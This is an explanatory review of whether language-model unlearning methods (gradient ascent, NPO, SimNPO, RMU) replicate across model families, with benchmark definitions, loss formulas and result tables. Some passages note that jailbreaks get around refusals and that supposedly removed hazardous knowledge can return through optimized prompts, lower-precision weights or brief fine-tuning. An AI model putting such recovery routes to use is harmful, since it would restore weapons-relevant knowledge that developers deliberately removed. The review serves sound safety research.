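# Have language-model unlearning methods replicated? The record across model families and sizes

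## What is unlearning, and what would it mean for a method to replicate?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a finished language model and leave the rest intact. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, and much of that text can leave traces in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These traces can include sensitive material such as someone's home address, whole pages of a novel, or laboratory techniques for working with dangerous viruses. The developer assembles a forget set, the text whose knowledge the model should lose, and usually a retain set, text on which the model should stay as it was. Among the methods, gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, negative preference optimization (NPO) is a bounded variant of gradient ascent, and representation misdirection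 (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on forget text.

Privacy law was the original motive for unlearning. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, note that a developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot wait until the next model comes out. They also point to copyright suits against GitHub and OpenAI. Dangerous knowledge is a more recent concern. Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but prompts known as jailbreaks can get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge could not provide it even if jailbroken. They chiefly have in mind models that a company runs on its own computers, and concede that their method does not stop anyone who has the weights from teaching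 the model that knowledge again.

The clean way to remove a text's influence is to delete it from the training data and train again from scratch, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do on request. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add that outside evaluators rarely have the original training data they would need to build the retrained model even for comparison. Most re-runs rely on three benchmarks, which address this problem differently. In TOFU and MUSE, a model first learns the material through fine-tuning (a short further round of training), so a reference model that never saw the material is cheap to produce. WMDP tests knowledge that the model picked up in its original training, so it has no such reference model, and results are compared with blind guessing instead.

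### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to what someone would need to build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Li and colleagues published the first edition with 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The forget sets are biology papers from PubMed and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Methods never train on the questions, so a low score means that forgetting spread from the forget sets to the test. Li and colleagues did not remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether doing so was worth the damage to general ability. Their first models were Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral with seven billion weights, and Yi-34B-Chat, which has 34 billion.

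To score WMDP, the evaluator compares how likely the model rates each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the most likely as its answer, rather than having the model write one out. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with the same floor, measures utility, meaning what the model can still do outside the forget set. If both scores fall towards 25%, the model has collapsed, and its low WMDP score is not evidence of selective forgetting.

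CUT, the method in the first edition, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues describe the WMDP scores as nearly random. That is fair for cybersecurity, but on the 1,520 biology questions, random guessing would score between about 22.8% and 27.2% in 95% of cases. The model's 29.3% is well above that range, so it probably kept a little biology knowledge. In a later edition, Li and colleagues reduced the set to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with RMU. The two editions use different tests, so a gap of a few points between their scores is not evidence of a failed replication.

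For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the facts appear nowhere else, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

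TOFU's forgetting score needs some unpacking. For every question about a forgotten author, the evaluator computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A model that still knows the author favours the correct answer, so its ratios are low. The evaluator collects the ratios from the unlearned model and from a reference model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two distributions by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. "Forget quality" is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models, and Maini and colleagues use 0.05 as the threshold. Forgetting 2 authors gives the test 40 questions, while forgetting 20 gives it 400. Because a larger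 sample exposes smaller differences, the same imperfection can pass on the small split and fail on the large one.

Utility in TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures of answer quality each applied to questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a method that badly damages one ability gets a low utility score even if it preserves the others. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

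MUSE uses real text. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, on which Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B. In its Books part, ICLM-7B must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what a fan encyclopedia says about them. MUSE has six criteria. After unlearning, the model should not continue passages word for word, answer questions about their content, or reveal that it was trained on them. The method should also preserve the model's utility, work on larger forget sets, and handle several removal requests in a row. The first two criteria use ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

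Zero is not the target here. On questions about the News forget set, the model that had read the articles scored 63.9, and the reference model that had never read them still scored 33.1, because some answers share words with any sensible guess. A method that reaches 0 has overshot or destroyed the model. The privacy criterion makes the same point formally. A membership inference attack tries to tell training text from unseen text by how familiar the model finds it, and its success is a number called AUC, which is 0.5 when the attacker does no better than a coin toss. MUSE then computes

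privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

and accepts values within 5% of zero. If the retrained model gives 0.50 and the unlearned one 0.75, leakage is +50%: the model finds the deleted text suspiciously unfamiliar, and that gives the deletion away.

### Undoing training and removing a concept

The benchmarks also differ in the goal they set for a method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that "unlearning" has come to refer to two tasks. Untraining aims for the model that would have resulted from training without the specific examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, aims for the model that would have resulted from training without any examples of a concept, when the forget set contains only a sample of those examples.

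For untraining there is an accepted formal standard. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a spread of possible models, and the standard requires that for any set R of models

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the procedures apart. For the removal of a concept Triantafillou and colleagues offer only a sketch of a definition, and they leave the measure of closeness open.

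Suppose the training data include 1,000 articles on a virus and the forget set holds ten of them. A model trained on the other 990 would answer questions about the virus about as well as before. Perfect untraining may therefore change almost nothing, and the model may still answer questions about the ten articles correctly. Concept removal means also erasing what the model learned from the other 990, with only the ten as a sample. Deleting a user's data is a case of untraining, and removing weapons knowledge is a case of concept removal. The two need different measures of success. A membership attack is a proper test of untraining but a poor test of concept removal, because it can fail to detect that a model was trained on the ten articles even when the model still answers questions about the virus correctly.

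*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applies this distinction to the benchmarks. (This is Peter Triantafillou, not the Eleni Triantafillou who argued for the distinction.) The paper classes WMDP as concept removal and puts TOFU and MUSE-News nearer to untraining. It places MUSE-Books in between, because the novels are memorized passages that also make up one coherent fictional world. TOFU's placement is debatable, because its forget set contains every pair about each chosen author, and the two definitions coincide when S is all of S-full. TOFU stands apart more because the model learned its content through brief fine-tuning on a few isolated facts, whereas a model's knowledge of biology comes from countless overlapping sources. With WMDP, nobody outside the developer can be sure that the PubMed papers in the forget set were ever in the model's training data.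 If they were not, there is nothing to untrain, and only the concept-removal definition can apply.

A method that does well on TOFU and badly on WMDP has not necessarily failed to replicate. It may be a sound method for untraining that was tested on a different task. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a precedent in work on corrupted training data, where algorithms that worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some of them.

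### Four kinds of re-run

A re-run is a new application of a method by people other than its authors. The meaning of "it did not replicate" depends on what the re-run kept fixed.

The strictest re-run uses the same model and the same code. This is possible for RMU because the project's read-me file (copied on Ecosyste.ms) links to unlearned checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, of Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B-Chat and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The file also provides a notebook with the settings for each model and names the version of the evaluation software. If such a re-run doesn't reproduce the published figure, that figure may have depended on a lucky random seed or an unrecorded setting, or it may be a mistake.

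When another group writes its own code for the same model, a failure to replicate is harder to interpret. Either the published description omits something the result depends on, or the new code has a fault. Telling which requires comparing the two programs.

Re-running a method on a new model family or size tests whether it is general. (A family is the models of one developer and design line, such as Llama or Qwen.) If the method fails there, the original result still stands but applies more narrowly, unless unsuitable settings caused the failure. CUT, for example, acts on one layer of the network, chosen by number, with a fixed strength, and these settings may not suit a model with more layers or larger internal values. A failure after a fresh search for settings is therefore much stronger evidence that the method isn't general than a failure with the old ones. It also matters who did the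 search, because researchers proposing a new method have little reason to tune the methods they compare it with as carefully as their own. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports RMU on Phi-1.5B as well as Zephyr-7B, but only as a baseline for a new method. Ataee and Triantafillou had less stake in which method won, since they ran 12 existing methods on models from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-32B to test a diagnostic tool.

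The last kind gives the same checkpoint a new test. This can show that a model still has the knowledge it seemed to lack, even if its original low score was measured correctly. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in CUT models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that broke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps still got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, but they tried it on just one question from each field. Ataee and Triantafillou list later work on various methods in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back with optimized prompts, lower-precision weights, or a single step of fine-tuning.

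### The recovered fraction

Tests of this last kind need a common scale, because a rise of ten points means one thing when unlearning took away twelve and another when it took away forty. The recovered fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that a later intervention restores:

recovered fraction = (accuracy after the intervention − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

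For example, a hypothetical model scores 70% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 50% after some further training. It lost 40 points and regained 20, so the recovered fraction is 20/40, or one half. A value of 0 means the model regained none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it regained all of it. The value can exceed 1 if the intervention teaches the model more than it knew at first. Lucky guesses on a four-option test do not distort the measure, because the usual correction for guessing rescales all three accuracies linearly, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

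The recovered fraction can mislead on its own. Suppose a weaker method takes the same model only from 70% to 45%, and the same further training again brings it to 50%. The fraction is now 5/25, or one fifth, so the weaker method looks more durable even though both models end at 50%. If unlearning removed only four points, a recovery of two also counts as one half but may be just noise. And if the unlearned model had collapsed, part of the rise may come from the model regaining its general ability to answer questions, which would show up as a rise in MMLU over the same training.

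## Did gradient ascent and negative preference optimization repeat their first results?

NPO's main advantage over gradient ascent (GA) has replicated. When both methods have the same safeguards, NPO usually damages a model less. The original NPO experiments also produced models that passed TOFU's forgetting test and were still useful, but outside groups have not reliably reproduced that result. Much of this follows from the methods' loss functions, which training minimizes.

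### Gradient ascent and collapse

A language model gives every text a probability p, and ordinary training raises log p for the training texts. GA lowers it for the forget set:

GA loss = average of log p over the forget set

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. They tried to erase passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were easy to extract from the models, and stopped once a model predicted the passages no better than text it had not been trained on. When they targeted 32 passages at once, the largest model's accuracy in predicting the passages' next tokens fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while its average on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model's benchmark average fell further, from 43.4% to 39.9%,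 and its dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

GA already had limits in these experiments. Erasing 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, though Jang and colleagues avoided almost all of the damage by erasing the passages in four successive batches of 32. The damage also depended on the kind of text. Forgetting eight passages from the Enron emails lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark performance by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight from patent documents lowered it by 4.5.

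Later variants add a term for the retain set, with a weight λ. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training:

GradDiff loss = GA loss − λ × average of log p over the retain set

The KL-regularized variant penalizes any change in the model's predictions on the retain set:

GA+KL loss = GA loss + λ × average KL divergence from the original model on the retain set

KL divergence measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

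GA damages models because log p has no lower limit. It is about −4.6 when p is 1% and about −9.2 when p is 0.01%. The gradient makes this worse. For a single token, the gradient on the model's output is proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training, it shrinks as the model learns the token and p nears 1. Under GA, it grows as p nears 0, so it is largest when the model has almost nothing left to forget. The resulting updates also change weights that the model uses for everything else.

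Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which utility drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. When they used GA to forget 1% of TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then declined drastically. GradDiff behaved the same way. Adding a retain term doesn't remove the cause, because the retain term cannot fall below zero but the forget term can fall without limit, so their sum has no lower bound. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

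### How NPO slows the collapse

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chat models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Let p₊ and p₋ be the current model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₊ and q₋ those of a reference model, which is the model before this training. DPO minimizes the average of

−(1/β) × log σ(β log(p₊/q₊) − β log(p₋/q₋))

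Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how soon the training pressure eases. The loss is low when the model has moved towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. In unlearning, the forget text can play the part of the rejected answer, but there is no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred term and double the constant in front. Writing p and q for the current and the reference model's probability of the forget text, they get

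NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β log(p/q)) = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/q)^β)

averaged over the forget set. This loss has a floor of 0, because (p/q)^β can shrink no further than zero. Its gradient points the same way as GA's, multiplied for each text by a weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

At the start, p equals q, so W is 1 and NPO does the same thing as GA. With β = 0.1, W falls to about 0.54 when log(p/q) reaches −10, to 0.24 at −20 and to 0.013 at −50, where NPO has almost stopped lowering that text's probability. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA.

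Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. Logarithmic growth is slow but unbounded, so the proof supports slower collapse under NPO but does not rule collapse out.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU and averaged the results over five random seeds. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of negative preference optimization (NPO) passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the utility. They then had the model forget 50% and 90% of the authors. After they raised the retain term's weight to 5 and 12 respectively, forget quality was above 0.05 and utility was above 0.55. Without that adjustment, forget quality at 50%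 was about 0.001.

The comparison used results from the epoch (pass through the forget set) where each method had its best forget quality. Finding that epoch requires a retrained reference model, which a developer with a real deletion request would not have. The choice of epoch matters more for GA, whose forget quality fell sharply soon after its peak, than for NPO, whose forget quality levelled off.

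### What SimNPO changes

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the reference model is NPO's weak point. They include three of NPO's four inventors, so their experiments are not an independent test of the method.

Fan and colleagues object that NPO behaves like GA early on, because W starts at 1 for every text. They saw utility drop more in NPO's early epochs than in SimNPO's. They also object that W depends on how far a text's probability has moved from its starting point, not on how probable the text still is. If two texts have fallen to the same probability, the one that started higher has the lower p/q, so NPO pushes it down less. To test this, they trained a model on only half of TOFU's 5% forget set and then applied unlearning to both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half used in training and 0.47 on the other half. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both.

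Answer length causes a related problem. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a value of −50 means a modest change per token in a 200-token answer but a drastic one in a 20-token answer. On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. In an artificial test with a tiny GPT-2 model trained on sequences of ten symbols, NPO also had to disturb the retained sequences more than SimNPO did to forget short sequences equally well.

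SimNPO drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length in tokens, n:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log p)

The weight on GA's gradient becomes

W′ = (1/n) × 2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n))

The quantity p^(1/n) is the model's typical probability per token. With β = 2.5, a value in the range Fan and colleagues searched, the fraction after 1/n is 0.99 when the typical probability is 0.99, 0.30 when it is 0.5, and 0.006 when it is 0.1. A text to which the model assigns low probability therefore gets a weak update from the first step, whereas NPO would start it at full strength.

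Fan and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. All but GA include a retain term.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| GA | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

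The gap between NPO and the two GA methods is very large, but Fan and colleagues tuned only NPO and SimNPO and ran the GA methods with settings from earlier papers. SimNPO's lead over NPO is weaker evidence than it looks, because forget quality is a p-value, and Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that it may not separate methods well once it exceeds 0.1.

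TOFU's overall utility score also barely reflects a large loss of knowledge about the retained authors. After NPO at 5%, the overlap between the model's answers about them and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Overall utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, because it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest scores, and some of those rose slightly, such as the one for the probability of correct answers about real authors. With SimNPO the overlap fell to 0.54, so both methods removed about half of the model's recall of people it was supposed to remember.

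### The first outside test

Reports on gradient ascent (GA) conflicted before MUSE. Lee and colleagues write that GA had worked on Enron emails but seriously harmed a model that had to forget toxic comments. They tested GA and negative preference optimization (NPO) on MUSE's two 7B models, using each method alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a KL term. The table gives MUSE's overlap scores for questions about the forget set and the retain set, with the retain-set score as the measure of utility.

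| Method | News: forget set | News: utility | Books: forget set | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| NPO + retain training | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| GA + KL | 50.2 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
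| NPO + KL | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

Lee and colleagues write that all eight methods they tested reduced utility by 24.2% to 100%, and that GradDiff and NPO with retain training were among those that eliminated it. The losses in their table are smaller. There, NPO with a KL term reduced utility on News by 17.4% relative to the retrained model, and only GA and NPO, each used alone, eliminated it.

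In all four comparisons with the same retain term, NPO kept more utility than GA. On Books it did so with about the same amount of forgetting, which fits the prediction that NPO collapses more slowly. On News, NPO with retain training kept more utility than GradDiff but forgot far less, and with a KL term NPO and GA performed almost the same.

None of the versions came close to the retrained model on both forgetting and utility. On News, NPO with a KL term reduced the model's utility by 9.8 points from 55.2 and lowered the forget score by 14.9 points, about half of the 30.8 needed to match the retrained model. On Books, NPO with retain training eliminated every correct answer about the novels but also two thirds of the model's original utility.

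NPO alone collapsed as completely as GA. Lee and colleagues planned to stop training after the first epoch in which utility fell below the retrained model's. On News that threshold was 55.0, so if they kept to the rule, NPO alone fell from at least 55.0 to zero within a single epoch, too fast for a check once per epoch to catch. MUSE's NPO code also differs from the original's, so the data may not account for the whole gap between TOFU and MUSE. GA alone came closest to passing the privacy test on News, with a leakage of 5.2% against a limit of 5%, even though the model was useless.

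Lee and colleagues also enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and utility was lowest at the largest size. When they instead made four successive requests of 0.8 million tokens each, utility tended to fall further with each request. Jang and colleagues found the opposite with their four batches, but their 128 passages totaled only about 26,000 tokens, and they stopped unlearning each batch as soon as it met their definition of forgotten. Erasing in stages may still work for small requests, but MUSE gives no reason to expect it to work for a large archive.

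SimNPO did better than NPO on MUSE, but only in runs by its inventors, Fan and colleagues, who tuned SimNPO and left the older methods at MUSE's settings. On Books, utility fell from 67.0 before unlearning to 48.3 with SimNPO and 23.7 with NPO. On News, utility was 39.7 with SimNPO and 37.6 with NPO, and SimNPO still scored 44.8 on questions about the forget set, well above the retrained model's 33.3.

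### A re-run with fresh tuning

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, gave the older methods a better chance to perform well. They were proposing a way to evaluate unlearning rather than a new method, and they tuned each method's settings extensively on TOFU, using both Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5.

They measured forgetting by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that the model must see before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs 10 of an answer's 40 tokens, the score is 0.75. They also found a way around the problem that one method may forget more while another retains more. After unlearning, they blended the new weights with the old ones:

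blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

For each method they chose the largest α at which the model kept most of its original extraction strength on the retained authors, so they could compare the methods on forgetting alone. The table gives extraction strength on the forget set after blending; lower is better.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | 5% | 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | 5% | 10% |
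|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GA | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GA + KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Wang and colleagues did not find NPO's large lead over GradDiff on TOFU. On Llama-2-7B, GA with a KL term beat NPO on every split. On Phi-1.5, NPO won clearly on the 1% and 10% forget sets and tied on the 5% set. The largest forget set was not always the hardest, so they conclude that which authors are chosen matters as well as how many.

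GA alone seems to do well on Phi-1.5 at 5% and 10% because the model mostly lost the exact wording. On reworded versions of the same questions and answers, the model's extraction strength at 5% was 0.237 before unlearning and 0.235 after, so it had forgotten almost nothing. On the reworded test, NPO beat GA in five of the six cases in the table, all except Llama-2-7B at 1%.

Before blending, GA's extraction strength was near zero on both the forget set and the retained authors, so GA had wrecked the model. NPO's extraction strength stayed well above zero on the forget set. Wang and colleagues interpreted these results as GA unlearning too much and NPO too little.

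The settings may explain part of NPO's weakness. Wang and colleagues settled on β = 0.5 and a retain weight of 20, whereas Fan and colleagues had searched β from 0.05 to 0.2 and retain weights from 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 0.5, W falls to 0.013 when log(p/q) reaches −10, instead of −50 as with β = 0.1, so NPO's forgetting gradient fades much sooner. Zhang and colleagues had also seen forget quality drop when they raised the retain weight from 2 to 5. Lower values of both settings would presumably have caused more forgetting and more damage, the same trade-off that MUSE exposed.

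All of these tests used models with about seven billion weights or fewer, and newer generations have long since replaced them. Ataee and Triantafillou extend the comparison to newer model families.

Later work also raises doubts about what NPO learns from a forget set. Pal and colleagues tested NPO and RMU on parts of the MUSE and WMDP forget sets. A random 5% of the texts produced about the same forgetting as the full set, provided training ran longer. They attribute this to a small number of influential keywords. If training on one article in twenty also makes the model fail on the other nineteen, NPO is suppressing a subject or style rather than individual articles. This may help explain the damage on MUSE News, where the retained and forgotten articles come from the same source and only the retain term keeps NPO from suppressing both.

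## Did RMU's result on Zephyr-7B carry over to other models?

RMU and its close variants have lowered the WMDP scores of Yi, Mixtral, Mistral and Llama 3 models to about the same level as Zephyr-7B's, though the models usually lost a few points on MMLU. The settings carried over less well. Li and colleagues used a coefficient 46 times larger on two of their three models than on the third, and other groups have needed very different values. On all three of the original models, RMU also removed harmless knowledge closely related to the forget topic.

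### How RMU works

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the forget text in the model's output, while RMU acts on the layers inside the network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Zephyr-7B), and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers called the token's activation. Li and colleagues found that if an early layer's activations on hazardous text become very large, the later layers have trouble processing them.

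The developer first chooses a layer and draws a vector u with one random number between 0 and 1 for each entry in the layer's activation. The developer then scales u to length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout training. Because no entry is negative, vectors drawn this way tend to point in similar directions. In a large model, two of them have a cosine of about 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction.

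Let h be the activation of a token at the chosen layer in the model under training, and h₀ the activation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The two loss terms are

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of the retain set

and RMU minimizes

RMU loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars denote a vector's length (its norm). The forget loss pulls every activation on forget text towards a single point, at distance c from zero in the direction u. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of that loss.

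Training alternates between biology and cybersecurity texts. It updates only the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) in the chosen layer and the two before it, where Li and colleagues believe the model's knowledge is stored. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with Wikitext as the retain set. They say this is because a retain set too similar to the forget set teaches the model the forgotten material again.

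CUT, the method in the first version of the WMDP paper, pushed activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction so that the model would respond as if it knew little about the subject. Li and colleagues tested CUT's parts and found that the forgetting came from the larger activations, not the direction. RMU therefore keeps the length of CUT's target but replaces its direction with a random one.

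Later experiments support that finding. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method closely related to RMU that adds a vector to the original activation instead of replacing the activation. On Zephyr-7B, a random vector lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a vector associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2%. On Mistral-7B, the score fell from 55.7% to 25.5% with the random vector and 25.0% with the truthfulness vector. The direction did affect other behaviour, since the truthfulness vector raised Zephyr's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random one left it almost unchanged.

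### The original three models

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models that were among the best of their size in early 2024. The table lists the settings for each model and its percent accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | Layer | c | α | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
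| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

No model lost more than two points on MMLU. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the largest drop was from 7.33 to 7.10, on Zephyr. Three older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr, even after a search for good settings. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU by seven points.

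All six WMDP scores are above the range that guessing would produce, which in this edition ends at about 27.4% for biology and 26.9% for cybersecurity, though Li and colleagues again describe them as near random. RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The results were weakest on Mixtral, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. Later work has examined this type of model more closely.

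The table shows that RMU can work on a model five times the size of Zephyr, but not that Zephyr's settings would have worked there, because Li and colleagues searched for a layer, tuned α and chose c for each model. They used the same layer number for Zephyr and Mixtral, but set c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for Mixtral.

### Why a fixed coefficient can fail

The coefficient c is an absolute length, but the length of activations varies between models and between layers. In a typical language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, so activations tend to get longer in later layers.

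Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, with the target activation length, c, fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they started out longer, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss never settled near its minimum.

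A made-up example shows why. Suppose that activations on forget text have length 5 in one layer and 50 in another, that both are at right angles to u, and that c is 6.5. By Pythagoras, the forget loss starts at 5² + 6.5² = 67.25 in the first layer and 50² + 6.5² = 2,542.25 in the second. Now suppose training turns both activations to point along u without changing their lengths. The loss falls to (6.5 − 5)² = 2.25 in the first layer, a drop of 97%, but only to (50 − 6.5)² = 1,892.25 in the second, a drop of 26%. Training can remove the rest only by shrinking the second activation to about an eighth of its length, but forgetting is caused by activations growing.

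Using a very large c everywhere is risky, since Huu-Tien and colleagues found that raising c on Zephyr lowered WMDP accuracy further but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. They also added a fixed amount of noise to the activations of Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured how much the output of later layers changed. Noise added at deeper layers had less effect, so those layers probably need a larger disturbance to produce the same change.

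Their solution, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length in proportion to the original activation:

adaptive forget loss = average of ‖h − β × ‖h₀‖ × u‖² over the forget set

Huu-Tien and colleagues used β = 5 for their reported results. With that value, the targets in the example have lengths 25 and 250, so both activations have to grow fivefold. Anyone using the method still has to choose β by trial, as the researchers acknowledge, but no longer has to search for a new c at every layer.

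### Adaptive RMU on four models

In the same experiments, Huu-Tien and colleagues re-ran plain RMU on Zephyr-7B with the original settings (layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200). The model scored 28.8% on biology, 28.8% on cybersecurity and 56.8% on MMLU. All three scores are within 2.4 points of those Li and colleagues published, so the Zephyr result replicated. Adaptive RMU at the same layer caused more forgetting, with scores of 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, but its MMLU score was lower, at 55.0%.

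Averaged over all layers of Zephyr, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 14.3 points more than plain RMU in biology and 6.6 points more in cybersecurity. The comparison favours Adaptive RMU because plain RMU had to use the same c at every layer. Li and colleagues got good results at layer 15 of Yi-34B with a c of 300, so a larger c might also have made plain RMU work at some of Zephyr's later layers.

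Huu-Tien and colleagues then ran Adaptive RMU on three more models, though without a plain RMU run for comparison. The table below covers some of the 29 layers they tried, and each cell shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, then MMLU.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
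| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
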